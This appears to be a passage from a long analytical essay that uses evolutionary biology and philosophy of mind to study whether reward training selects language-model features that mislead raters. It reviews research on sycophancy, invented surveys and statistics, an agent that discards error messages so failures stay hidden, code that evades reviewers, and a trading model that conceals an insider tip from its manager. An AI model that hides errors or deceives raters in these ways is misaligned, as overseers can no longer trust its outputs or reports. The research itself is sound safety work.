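The calculation works because a fifth of the base policy's answers are either confident and true or hedged and false. If every confident answer were false and every hedged one true, the covariance of the two features would equal their variance. The two equations would then determine only the sum of the gradients, so any division of that sum between falsity and confidence would fit. If only one answer in a hundred broke the pattern, the estimate would depend on a few answers in any sample of ordinary size. Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw warned of this problem, known as multicollinearity,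 in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (1987).

A feature that nobody has measured can be more misleading, because nothing in the result reveals it. If a developer labels answers as true or false but ignores their tone, the gradient for falsity is 0.156 / 0.24 = 0.65 for either reward. The developer would conclude that the reward model prefers falsity even when it only prefers confidence. Adding tone to the regression corrects this mistake, but leaving out length, formatting or the number of citations could cause the same one. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, accuses Okasha and Otsuka of setting aside hidden common causes for simplicity.

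Some confounders are easier to remove when studying language models than when studying wild animals. A well-fed bird may grow a long tail and also attract more mates, so that tail length predicts mating success without affecting it. Differences between prompts could create a similar correlation if hard questions led to answers that were both false and highly rated. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by computing the covariance separately for each prompt, though other differences between answers to the same prompt can still confound the result.

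A regression can also hide a cause if it includes too many variables. Lande and Arnold's regression assumes that every trait acts on success directly, but Svensson describes cases in which body shape affects how fast an animal feeds, and feeding rate affects survival. If researchers include feeding rate in the regression, the gradient for body shape can drop to zero even though body shape affects survival. Similarly, an invented survey might earn reward by making an answer seem well supported. If a developer includes a rating of how well supported each answer seems, the survey's gradient could fall to zero, and the survey would seem only correlated with reward even though it helped cause it.

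Features that work only in combination cause a different problem. Suppose the reward triples the weight of answers that are both confident and false and leaves all the others alone. The regression gives falsity and confidence a gradient of 0.59 each, but being false raises the relative success of a confident answer by 1.25 and has no effect on that of a hedged one. Lande and Arnold's full equation includes products of traits, which would detect the combination, and squared traits, which would detect a preference for answers of medium length. The number of products grows quickly with the number of features, and estimating each one requires enough answers.

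Some of these interactions come from the choice of scale. A reward model may add one bonus for confidence and another for falsity, with no further bonus for having both. The exponential turns added rewards into multiplied weights. If confidence triples the weight and falsity multiplies it by 1.875, an answer with both has 5.6 times the weight of an answer with neither, while adding the two separate increases would give 3.9 times. A regression on relative success would show an interaction that the reward model does not contain. A developer who has the reward model can avoid this by using the reward as the outcome.

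Frank (2026) argues in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that a regression of this kind only describes change until someone specifies what would stay fixed if a variable changed. He sees the same logic in backpropagation, which computes the gradient for a neural network's parameters, and thinks interactions make credit harder to assign in both.

Gradients also describe selection only at the time of measurement. According to Svensson, the biologist Alan Grafen objected in 1988 that most biologists want to know why red deer have such large antlers, not whether antlers are still changing. If training has made every answer confident, the trained policy's answers no longer vary in confidence, and a regression on them cannot show whether training selected for it. To find out, the developer has to use answers from the base policy and the reward model used in training.

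Mitchell-Olds and Shaw recommended treating every selection gradient as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Svensson's example is a study of long-tailed widowbirds, which live in Africa. Males with longer tails might have more mates only because healthier males both grow longer tails and attract more mates. In 1982 Malte Andersson shortened and lengthened males' tails by cutting and gluing feathers, and found that longer tails did increase mating success.

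## Falsity, persuasiveness and error-hiding as rival descriptions

Andersson's experiment worked because he could change a widowbird's tail and leave the rest of the bird alone. A developer who wants to run a similar test on the 410-metre answer must first decide which feature to alter. The answer is false and convincing, pleases the rater, and hides an error. If training makes such answers more common, there has been selection of all four features. It is harder to tell which of them there was selection for, because the features are not independent. An answer cannot hide an error without containing one, and it may please the rater because it is convincing.

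Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about a similar overlap in the case of a hungry frog.

### What the frog detects

A leopard frog flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing that passes at the right distance and speed. It cannot tell a fly from a pellet, but where frogs evolved, most such things were flies. Some state in the frog's brain links what it sees to the tongue flick. According to teleological theories of representation, that state represents whatever the frog's ancestors benefited from detecting, which could be small dark moving things, flies, or food. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state represents flies or food, but not if it represents small dark moving things. The difficulty of choosing between these descriptions is called the *indeterminacy problem*.

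Many philosophers have tried to choose between rival descriptions with Sober's counterfactuals, an approach Goode and Griffiths named the *target-of-selection argument*. If the small dark things had been pellets instead of flies, the frog's mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. So, on this argument, the frog detects flies. Sterelny stopped there, but Millikan and Shapiro also argued that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect some other food, so the frog detects food.

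Goode and Griffiths extended this reasoning to argue that, if food had not helped frogs to survive and reproduce, frogs would not have evolved to catch it, so the frog must represent "a fitness-enhancing thing". The same would be true of every representational state in every animal, which is absurd. They thought the argument went wrong by treating descriptions at different levels as rivals. A polar bear's coat enhances fitness by being warm, so both descriptions are true of it. In the same way, a neuroanatomist can say that the frog detects small dark things, an ecologist can say that it detects flies, and both can be right. Goode and Griffiths therefore regard the indeterminacy as real but harmless.

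Artiga rejects this diagnosis. If two descriptions differ only in level, as red and coloured do, whatever fits the more specific one must also fit the more general one. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, and a pellet can be small, dark and moving without being a fly. The candidate contents of the frog's state are therefore different properties, and talk of levels gives no reason not to compare them. Artiga also objects that if the content of the frog's state depends on what a biologist wants to explain, the theory no longer explains representation in purely natural terms.

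Artiga nevertheless thinks the target-of-selection argument fails, for another reason. Sober's test separates causes from properties that did nothing, like the colour of the balls. In the frog's case every candidate property was a cause, because frogs would probably have died out if flies had not been nutritious, or if flies had not been small, dark and moving. Sober's test also changes only the ball, whereas defenders of the target-of-selection argument have to change the frog as well, by imagining one that snaps at red triangles.

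This makes the verdict depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose that flies had lacked the proteins frogs need. Frogs might then have switched to other prey. But if all the other animals with those proteins had been too fast, too large or poisonous, frogs might have kept eating flies and adapted to different proteins. It is hard to believe that what real frogs detect depends on which of these would have happened.

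The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example from the philosopher Karen Neander that shows why there can be so many causes. A gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake, which lets it climb to richer pasture, which improves its health and chances of reproducing. There was selection for all of these effects because each helped by bringing about the next.

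The reward for the 410-metre answer may have come about in a similar way. The invented survey leads the rater to believe the figure, and so to prefer the answer and score it higher. If so, "cites a survey", "convincing" and "pleases the rater" describe successive stages of one process, and there was selection for all three. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends a similar conclusion about the frog, which tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Bergman argues that the content of the frog's state really is indeterminate along this series, much as vague words have no exact boundaries, and that this best explains why philosophers cannot agree on what the content is. Bergman (2024) adds that theorists still have to work out how much indeterminacy is acceptable.

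Some of the descriptions can still apply without the others. A rater may know that a reassuring answer is untrue and prefer it for its kindness. This is selection for pleasing the rater but not for convincing them, and nobody is misled. Falsity may merely accompany the features selected for, as the colour of the balls does, without being a stage in the process.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga later proposed a way to choose among candidate properties like those in the frog's case, using the example of a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes. On this proposal, the dragonfly's neurons represent the property that best explains why the other candidate properties occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the same thing is small, nutritious and free of poison. But the method chooses only among properties that helped to explain past success, so it could select falsity only if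 falsity had already helped to earn reward.

### The argument from undetected falsity

There is a simple argument that falsity never helps an answer earn reward, at least from a rater who is fooled. Reward depends only on what the rater detects. The Loch Ness rater looked nothing up and did not detect that the figure was wrong, so the error made no difference to the reward and there was no selection for it. The same would apply to every false answer that fools a rater, since a fooled rater has not noticed the mistake.

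*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model that supports much of this argument. In the model, a rater sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever outcome seems more valuable given those beliefs. Two situations that look the same to the rater get the same score. If the loch were 410 metres deep and the survey were real, the rater would read the same words and make the same choice.

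The first premise is also too simple, because reward in the model depends on what the rater expects as well as on what the rater detects. A rater who has learned that exact figures are often invented may mark one down without finding anything wrong with it. Lang and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they call unrealistic, in which the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly. The average score then equals the average true value, even if the rater sees nothing. So the falsity of many answers can lower the score of each one, which does not support the idea that training selects for falsity.

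The argument is sound, but the answer could still be deceptive. A male *Photinus* firefly does not detect that the flash comes from a predator, and he would have approached a real mate that flashed the same way. If undetected falsity ruled out deception, no animal could deceive another. The functional definition requires selection for causing a false belief, which is not the same as selection for being false.

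Suppose a rater gives 8 points to an answer she believes is correct and 3 to one she believes is wrong. She believes the 410-metre answer, so she gives it 8. A true answer in the same style would also get 8, so being false added nothing to the score. If she had known the facts, she would have given the 410-metre answer 3, so five of its points depended on her false belief. Lang and colleagues call this difference the *overestimation error*. It is zero for a rater who likes a confident tone for its own sake and would give the answer 8 points even after checking the figure.

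This shows that the false belief helped earn the reward for that answer. It does not yet show that the function of the answer's confident tone is to mislead, because the true answer also gained five points from being believed. If the tone spread because raters believe confident answers whether or not they are true, its function is to convince.

Lang and colleagues say that a policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with another policy, if raters overestimate it more and give it higher scores. This definition does not depend on which answers earned the reward, so a policy that adopted a confident tone in every answer could meet both conditions even if the tone had earned most of its reward in true answers.

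### Features that pay only when something is wrong

Some features can earn reward only by hiding an error. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that installs software while a rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, which changes the log only if the installation fails. The log then contains nothing instead of an error message, and the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it.

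Suppose the rater values a failed installation at −5 points and no attempt at 0, and thinks a silent log has a 20 per cent chance of concealing a failure. A silent log is then worth −1. Discarding the error messages raises the score of a failed installation from −5 to −1 and adds nothing to a successful one, so all the extra reward comes from failures the rater does not see. If the agent learns to discard error messages for this reason, training has selected for hiding errors, even though the rater never detected a hidden error.

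Lang and colleagues tested the example with a simulated rater. When the rater thought that a silent log was equally likely to mean a concealed failure or no attempt, the trained agent hid its errors. When she put the chance of a concealed failure at 90 per cent, it did not. In the equal-chances case, the agent still hid its errors even when training took the rater's exact beliefs into account. A success looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had discarded error messages, so her choices could not show how she valued one kind of success relative to the other.

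The agent adds the instruction beforehand, so it does not need to know that the installation has failed. Neander argues that evolution cannot have selected the frog's visual system for responding to nutrition, because the system responds in the same way whether or not a small dark thing is nutritious. Similarly, training cannot have selected the agent for responding to errors if it behaved the same way with and without them. But the function of the instruction depends on its effects, not on what triggers it, and the only effect that earned reward was hiding errors.

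Invented evidence may work in a similar way. In the example from Wen and colleagues, the model made up statistics to support a wrong option. The model could have quoted the passage if it had supported the answer, so inventing evidence probably helps most when the answer is wrong. A model that also invents evidence for correct answers, because inventing it is easier than looking for it, would be rewarded for that too.

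Even if such a feature functions to hide errors, the deceptive strategy need not have arisen independently within the model. Shkolnikov warns against inferring from a model's misleading behaviour that the strategy did, because it may come from the training data or the prompt.

### When the rater shares the mistake

The argument from undetected falsity looks weakest when the rater is also mistaken. If a rater believes that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, an answer that repeats this belief will probably beat one that corrects it, even if both have the same tone and length, because the rater is rewarding the false claim itself.

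There are two ways to make the false answer true, however, and they affect the score differently. If a developer changes the words so that the answer denies the link with arthritis, the score falls. If the words and the rater's belief stayed the same but cracking your knuckles really did cause arthritis, the score would not change. Training therefore selected for stating what the rater believes, and whether that belief was true made no difference. A developer who wants to remove the false claim can ignore this distinction, since the claim spread because of its content and changing the tone that raters reward would not remove it.

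The answer probably did not deceive the rater, who already held the belief. Artiga and Paternotte allow a state to be deceptive if its function is to prevent someone from getting information, as when an animal finds food and keeps silent. Agreeing with the rater would qualify if it earned reward by keeping the rater from learning the truth. But the rater more likely recognised a familiar claim and marked it as correct. In that case, the claim is an error on the functional account, even though training selected for its content.

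### Convincing or misleading

A feature's function is to convince if it would have earned the same reward in a true answer, and to mislead if it earned reward only in false answers. A developer can often tell the two functions apart this way.

A feature can also earn reward only when things have gone well. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print the log. They call this *overjustification*, because the agent gives accurate information even though the drawbacks of giving it outweigh the benefit. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

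The table uses invented numbers to show how much reward each feature might add.

| Feature | When the answer is true or the task succeeded | When the answer is false or the task failed | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | +4 | +4 | To convince |
| Discarding error messages | 0 | +4 | To mislead |
| Printing a long log | +4 | 0 | To inform |

Many features will fall between these cases. Suppose a phrase adds 2 points to a true answer and 5 to a false one, and the policy uses it equally often in both. If 90 per cent of the answers are true, the phrase gains an average of 1.8 points per answer from true answers and 0.5 from false ones. If half the answers are false, it gains 1 point from true answers and 2.5 from false ones. The rater is the same in both cases, but most of the gain comes from convincing people of truths in the first and of falsehoods in the second. If functions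 come in degrees, as Bourrat proposes, this phrase could have both functions to some extent.

A feature can also be false in itself. An invented survey misleads the rater about the evidence even when the depth it supports is correct. The nearest true version is an answer that cites a real survey, and a rater who checks nothing would reward that equally. By the developer's test, the function of citing surveys is to convince the rater, and the invented surveys might only be by-products.

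Whether invented surveys are by-products of training depends on which answers they replaced. If the base policy sometimes admitted that it knew of no survey, and those answers lost to answers that invented one, then inventing surveys spread because raters believed the surveys were real, and its function is to mislead raters about the evidence. If instead the policy learned from answers with real surveys to cite surveys everywhere, and invented surveys increased along with other citations, the inventions are errors that arose as a by-product. The raters' scores for finished answers would look the same in both cases, so a developer would need a record of which answers competed during training to distinguish them.

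The same difficulty affects a confident tone, which can be described more narrowly as sounding confident without knowing the answer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who speak this way in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead others away from it, whereas a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, does not care whether a statement is true as long as it has the right effect on the audience. Frankfurt was writing about a speaker's attitude, and a language model may have no attitude to the truth. But if raters who check nothing reward confidence equally in true and false answers, training similarly favors a confident tone whether or not the answer is true.

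An account that treats deception as a kind of manipulation might class such a tone as deceptive even if its function is only to convince. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) began as a defence of that account, but its author abandoned the account, partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments.

Frankfurt thought that the bullshitter does misrepresent one thing, which is what he is doing, since his listeners assume that he is trying to get things right. A confident answer can give a similar false impression, because readers take the tone as a sign that the speaker has good grounds. If the policy correctly guesses a depth of 230 metres and states it flatly, it still gives the false impression that it had grounds for the figure. A developer who only replaced false figures with true ones would not discover whether this impression had earned the reward, since both versions would give it.

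The developer could instead leave the answer unchanged and vary what the raters know. One group would see only the answer, and another would also learn that the model gave a different depth each time someone repeated the question. If the second group scored the answer lower, part of the answer's reward depended on raters believing that the model knew the depth. If the scores were the same, the raters liked the tone for its own sake.

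## Experiments on which features earned the reward

Developers can measure how much of an answer's reward depended on a rater's false belief by varying what raters know. Researchers have more often varied the answers to see how raters and reward models respond, or varied the reward to see how the trained policy changes. Others have tested whether finished models prefer a falsehood more strongly when it can mislead someone.

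### Raters' choices

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and used a regression, much as biologists do with correlated traits, to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred when the others were held fixed. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of comparisons not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features.

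Users are often right, so this result does not show that raters reward agreement with false beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's comparisons and two other collections with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such choices might still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong, and regressions on raters' choices cannot show whether it does.

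### Changing one feature at a time

Reward models are easier to test than raters because they can score any number of altered answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, including one that led a public ranking. To test for hedging, they wrote correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, each in two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". This gives the same four combinations as the Loch Ness answers.

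All five models scored an incorrect answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over the incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. These results may reflect a penalty for doubt rather than a bonus for certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models express uncertainty, reports earlier work by Zhou and colleagues in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with words that strengthened the claim, and gave negative scores to statements with words that weakened it.

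Fein and colleagues also intervened inside the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers unhedged, and removed the difference between the two averages from every list. All five models then penalised hedging less, and their average accuracy on a broad set of comparisons stayed at 70.1 per cent. Each model still scored the direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but scored the hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The penalty for hedging was evidently separable from the models' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

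Answer length affected the five reward models differently. The oldest ranked correct answers above incorrect ones much more often when the correct answer was long than when it was short. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. When a policy's answers grow longer, it is therefore not safe to assume that its reward model favored length.

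To test agreement, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message without changing the answers being scored. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. One of the better models favoured the suggested answer 99.6 per cent of the time when it was correct, but also 58.3 per cent of the time when it was incorrect. Because the answers did not change, differences in style cannot explain why the wrong ones began to score highest. This removes the main doubt about the measurements by Shapira and colleagues, whose agreeing and correcting answers may have differed in tone.

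The oldest model agreed with 63.3 per cent of incorrect suggestions but only 60.2 per cent of correct ones, although it had ranked those same correct answers first when there was no suggestion. Much of the change in its answers may come from having any suggestion in the prompt, correct or not. The other four models agreed with 23.7 to 58.3 per cent of incorrect suggestions and 84.0 to 99.6 per cent of correct ones.

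If a false answer wins only when the user has suggested it, it wins because it agrees with the user, not because it is false. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreement with the same method they used on the penalty for hedging, but they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. One explanation is that the reward models respond to agreement itself and have no separate response to agreement with a mistake.

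### Where raters and reward models part

A reward model may favour features that people do not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They showed the resulting pairs to four reward models and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference and at −0.12 with people's.

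Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in the comparisons that the reward models had learned from, which included raters' choices. In a sample of 2,500 of those comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. This slight preference weakened when people judged pairs that differed mainly in jargon. The jargon in the original comparisons may have accompanied something else that raters liked, such as expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that a feature is more noticeable when a rewrite isolates it.

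If jargon only accompanied what raters liked, it was a free-rider in their comparisons. Once the reward model had learned to score jargon itself, jargon earned reward directly, so preference training with that model would select for it. The same could happen to invented surveys if raters preferred answers for their careful reasoning and those answers usually cited a source.

Changing the comparisons can undo some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which they had rewritten the losing answer to have more of a feature. Disagreement with human raters fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the reward models already favoured flattering rewrites less often than people did, and the new comparisons made them favour such rewrites even less.

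### Why imperfect rewrites weaken the tests

A language model told to change one feature of an answer and nothing else usually changes other things. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of lengthening a one-sentence answer on the benefits of regular exercise. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions the stress hormone cortisol and weakens "improves" to "may experience". If a reward model prefers the longer version, the reason could be the length, the extra facts or the more technical vocabulary.

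Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed that comparing a text's reward with that of its rewrite can be badly misleading. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a language model to rewrite every review so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should not affect the reward. One review that began "It wsa great to see smoe" scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began "Great to see some", scored −5.6. The comparison suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but the language model had also corrected the spelling without being asked.

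Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting the rewrite. The second rewrite restored the opening "It was" and kept the correct spelling, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because both have been through the same process. As they put errors into more of the words, the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero, while estimates from one rewrite or from the original reviews moved steadily away from zero. Applied to well-known reward models, the method gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that "length bias" in rewards may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons.

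They prove that the method works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under test. The first condition holds for spelling corrections, because the language model makes them whether it is adding a vowel or removing one. It may not hold for an invented survey, because adding or deleting one also changes the answer's length and authority, and rewriting twice does not cancel a difference that always comes with the feature. The second condition fails if a survey raises the reward model's score only in an answer that already sounds confident. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite, so these limits apply to their results too.

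Researchers have looked for better rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats a perfect altered text as unobtainable and uses approximations generated by a language model. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model graded rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites made with plain instructions averaged 9.38 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one. A method that first located the evidence for the feature in the text raised these averages to 9.60 and 9.32. Features are apparently harder to remove than to add, which makes it harder to estimate what an answer would have scored without, for example, an invented survey. The grades also depend on the grading model detecting every unwanted change.

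Changing whether an answer is true is often easier than changing its style, because a figure can be changed without altering the rest of the answer. Fein and colleagues made similarly simple edits in their hedging test, using a fixed phrase instead of a free rewrite. However, a fixed phrase tests only one way of hedging.

None of these tests involves training a policy, so they show what would earn reward if a policy produced it, but not what training reinforced.

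### Training with flawed and correct rewards

Wen and colleagues trained policies and then had people judge the results. In their question-answering task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models. One was trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments in the same task, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots. In the programming task, the automatic check described earlier rewarded passing the two simplest tests.

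Afterwards, 35 people with experience in reading and question answering judged the answers, and 10 students judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an output came from the policy before or after reward training. The table gives the results as percentages. Its last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so that the policies are compared on the same questions.

| Reward | Outputs approved | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong outputs approved |
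|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from judgements of the same task | up 6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Two simple program tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the rise in mistakes was not due to a few gullible ones. Evaluators were also no less careful, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests for them.

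The first two columns also show that, if correctness stayed exactly the same, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approving a wrong output adds to both approvals and mistakes, whereas approving a correct one adds to approvals and reduces mistakes. With the reward model from the same task, approvals rose by 6.0 points and mistakes by 15.6, so approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points as a share of all answers and approved correct answers fell by 4.8. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approved wrong and approved correct answers changed by +8.4 and +1.0 points respectively, and in programming by about +14.3 and zero.

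This may point to features that function to mislead, since a merely convincing style should help true answers too. It could also have happened because training made all the model's arguments more consistent. Wrong choices are harder to argue for, and before reward training the model sometimes defended one option but ended up supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. Greater consistency would therefore have helped the wrong choices most. If so, consistency spread because it makes any argument more convincing, even though its main effect on these evaluators was to hide mistakes. The evaluators' approval also came after training and earned the model no reward, so it cannot show directly which features the reward model had rewarded.

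Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test. People then judged the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. On the question-answering task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the model's arguments were not very convincing. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

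The control is good evidence that the flawed rewards, and not reward training in general, made wrong answers more convincing. It does not show whether those rewards selected for convincing arguments in general or for misleading ones in particular. In question answering, the correctness reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did not reward good arguments for either right or wrong answers. Separating the two explanations would take a third reward, given for convincing arguments only when the chosen option was correct. If wrong answers then became as convincing as they did under the flawed rewards, they would have done so even though convincing wrong answers were never rewarded.

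### Code that misled people nobody had rewarded it for misleading

The programming result comes closer to that missing experiment. Reward-trained programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the earlier model's programs, and evaluators had more trouble finding the errors in them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3 per cent. The evaluator spotted the mistake in the better program, which had a clear structure, but approved the worse one after it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

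During this training, an automatic check only ran two tests and no person read the code, so hard-to-read code cannot have earned reward by confusing a reader. The code may have been untidy simply because the model patched it together to pass two simple tests. The limit of 384 tokens might also have favoured dense code. On the functional account, the unreadable programs were errors that happened to mislead, although they raised approval of wrong programs by 18.3 points.

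Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward because it resembles human judgement. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with their evaluators' verdicts, which had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and 0.49 with true correctness. This explains why evaluators also tended to judge programs that passed the tests to be correct. But a program can earn a reward that resembles human judgement without misleading anyone.

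In question answering, by contrast, both rewards came from human judgements, so the reward model could have rewarded features because they had convinced people. Approved wrong answers rose by about 24 points in both versions of this task. In programming, a rise of nearly this size occurred without any reward for misleading people, so the size of the rise in question answering cannot establish selection for misleading people.

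### What the policy and the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind the question-answering experiment and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only the first several hundred tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question.

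A policy in this position has to guess. Chandna and colleagues found that it chose option B 88.5 per cent of the time after instruction tuning, and that it gave the same letter in about 98 per cent of its answers after their own reward training. A reward model without the passage cannot distinguish a right guess from a wrong one, so the score could depend on how well the argument read but hardly on whether the answer was true. About half the guesses were wrong, and the arguments for these became more convincing along with the rest.

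The missing text may also explain the invented quotations. A policy that cannot see the relevant part of a passage cannot quote it, so if arguments with quotations scored well, it could only get that score by making them up. As with the invented sonar survey, whether this counts as selection for misleading depends on what the inventions replaced, which may have been arguments that admitted the lack of evidence or just worse inventions.

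Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer model that could take in the whole passage, had it reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they kept the other changes but withheld the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the gain.

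They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The 28 per cent of answers that remained wrong might have become more convincing, as Wen and colleagues would predict, or less. Accuracy stayed flat in the run without the full text, but persuasiveness may still have grown, since a policy that cannot find the answer can still improve its arguments.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. They also say that they neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. The dispute is mainly about whether this was a realistic accident or an artificial setup. Both sides agree that the reward model lacked the information needed to tell whether an answer was true. The experiment shows what happens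 under such a reward but gives little evidence of how often developers use one.

### Rewards from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in real products where the feedback came from users. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-known case of sycophancy after a change in rewards. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained that it had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

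Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may be rating answers that flatter their own beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters' bias towards agreement is strongest in this situation. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and a thumbs-up does not show whether the user liked the praise, the advice or the length. The episode is better evidence that the mix of rewards affected sycophancy than that any one feature earned the extra approval.

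*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) measured whether training on human feedback makes a model indifferent to truth, in Frankfurt's sense. The study compared a model's claims with its own estimates of whether they were true. Its index is high when the two are unrelated, and low when the model is honest or consistently claims the opposite of its estimates. The index rose after preference training, as one would expect if the reward favoured attractive claims whether or not they were true. A reward for falsehood itself should have made the model tend to claim the opposite of its estimates. This evidence is indirect, because the index describes the model's answers and not the reward.

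### Testing the finished model

Developers who cannot see the rewards, as with most commercial models, can only study the model that training produced. The simplest approach is to ask it why it invented a survey, but an experiment by Shkolnikov suggests that the answer would not be useful evidence. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had produced identical text up to that point, yet when asked "which did you choose?", the models gave answers spread across all ten options, so they had not settled on a particular option when they replied "DONE". Once a run had named an option, the model's explanation fit that option. A model can therefore invent a reason afterwards to fit its answer.

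Counting false answers is also unreliable, because random sampling can produce a false answer even when the model gives the true one a higher probability. This sometimes happened in another of these experiments, in which models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. In cases where a false answer was possible, about one answer in five was false. Shkolnikov therefore compares the probabilities that a model gives to the true and false answers before sampling. Reward training, though, reinforces whichever sampled answers score well, so answers sampled by chance matter as much as preferred ones.

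Shkolnikov adapted a known insider-trading scenario to test whether a preference for a falsehood depends on misleading someone. The model plays an automated trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager, Amy, then asks whether it had received non-public information before the announcement, so "No" would be false. In one version, Amy knows only what is in the report. In the other, she has already seen the tip, so a denial could not fool her.

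When no money depended on the answer, the preference for concealment was higher when Amy did not know than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. This effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the honest reply was "yes", but only 8 points and 1 point when the honest reply was "no". A follow-up experiment tested whether the models were responding to how much the report could change Amy's beliefs, but the results were inconclusive.

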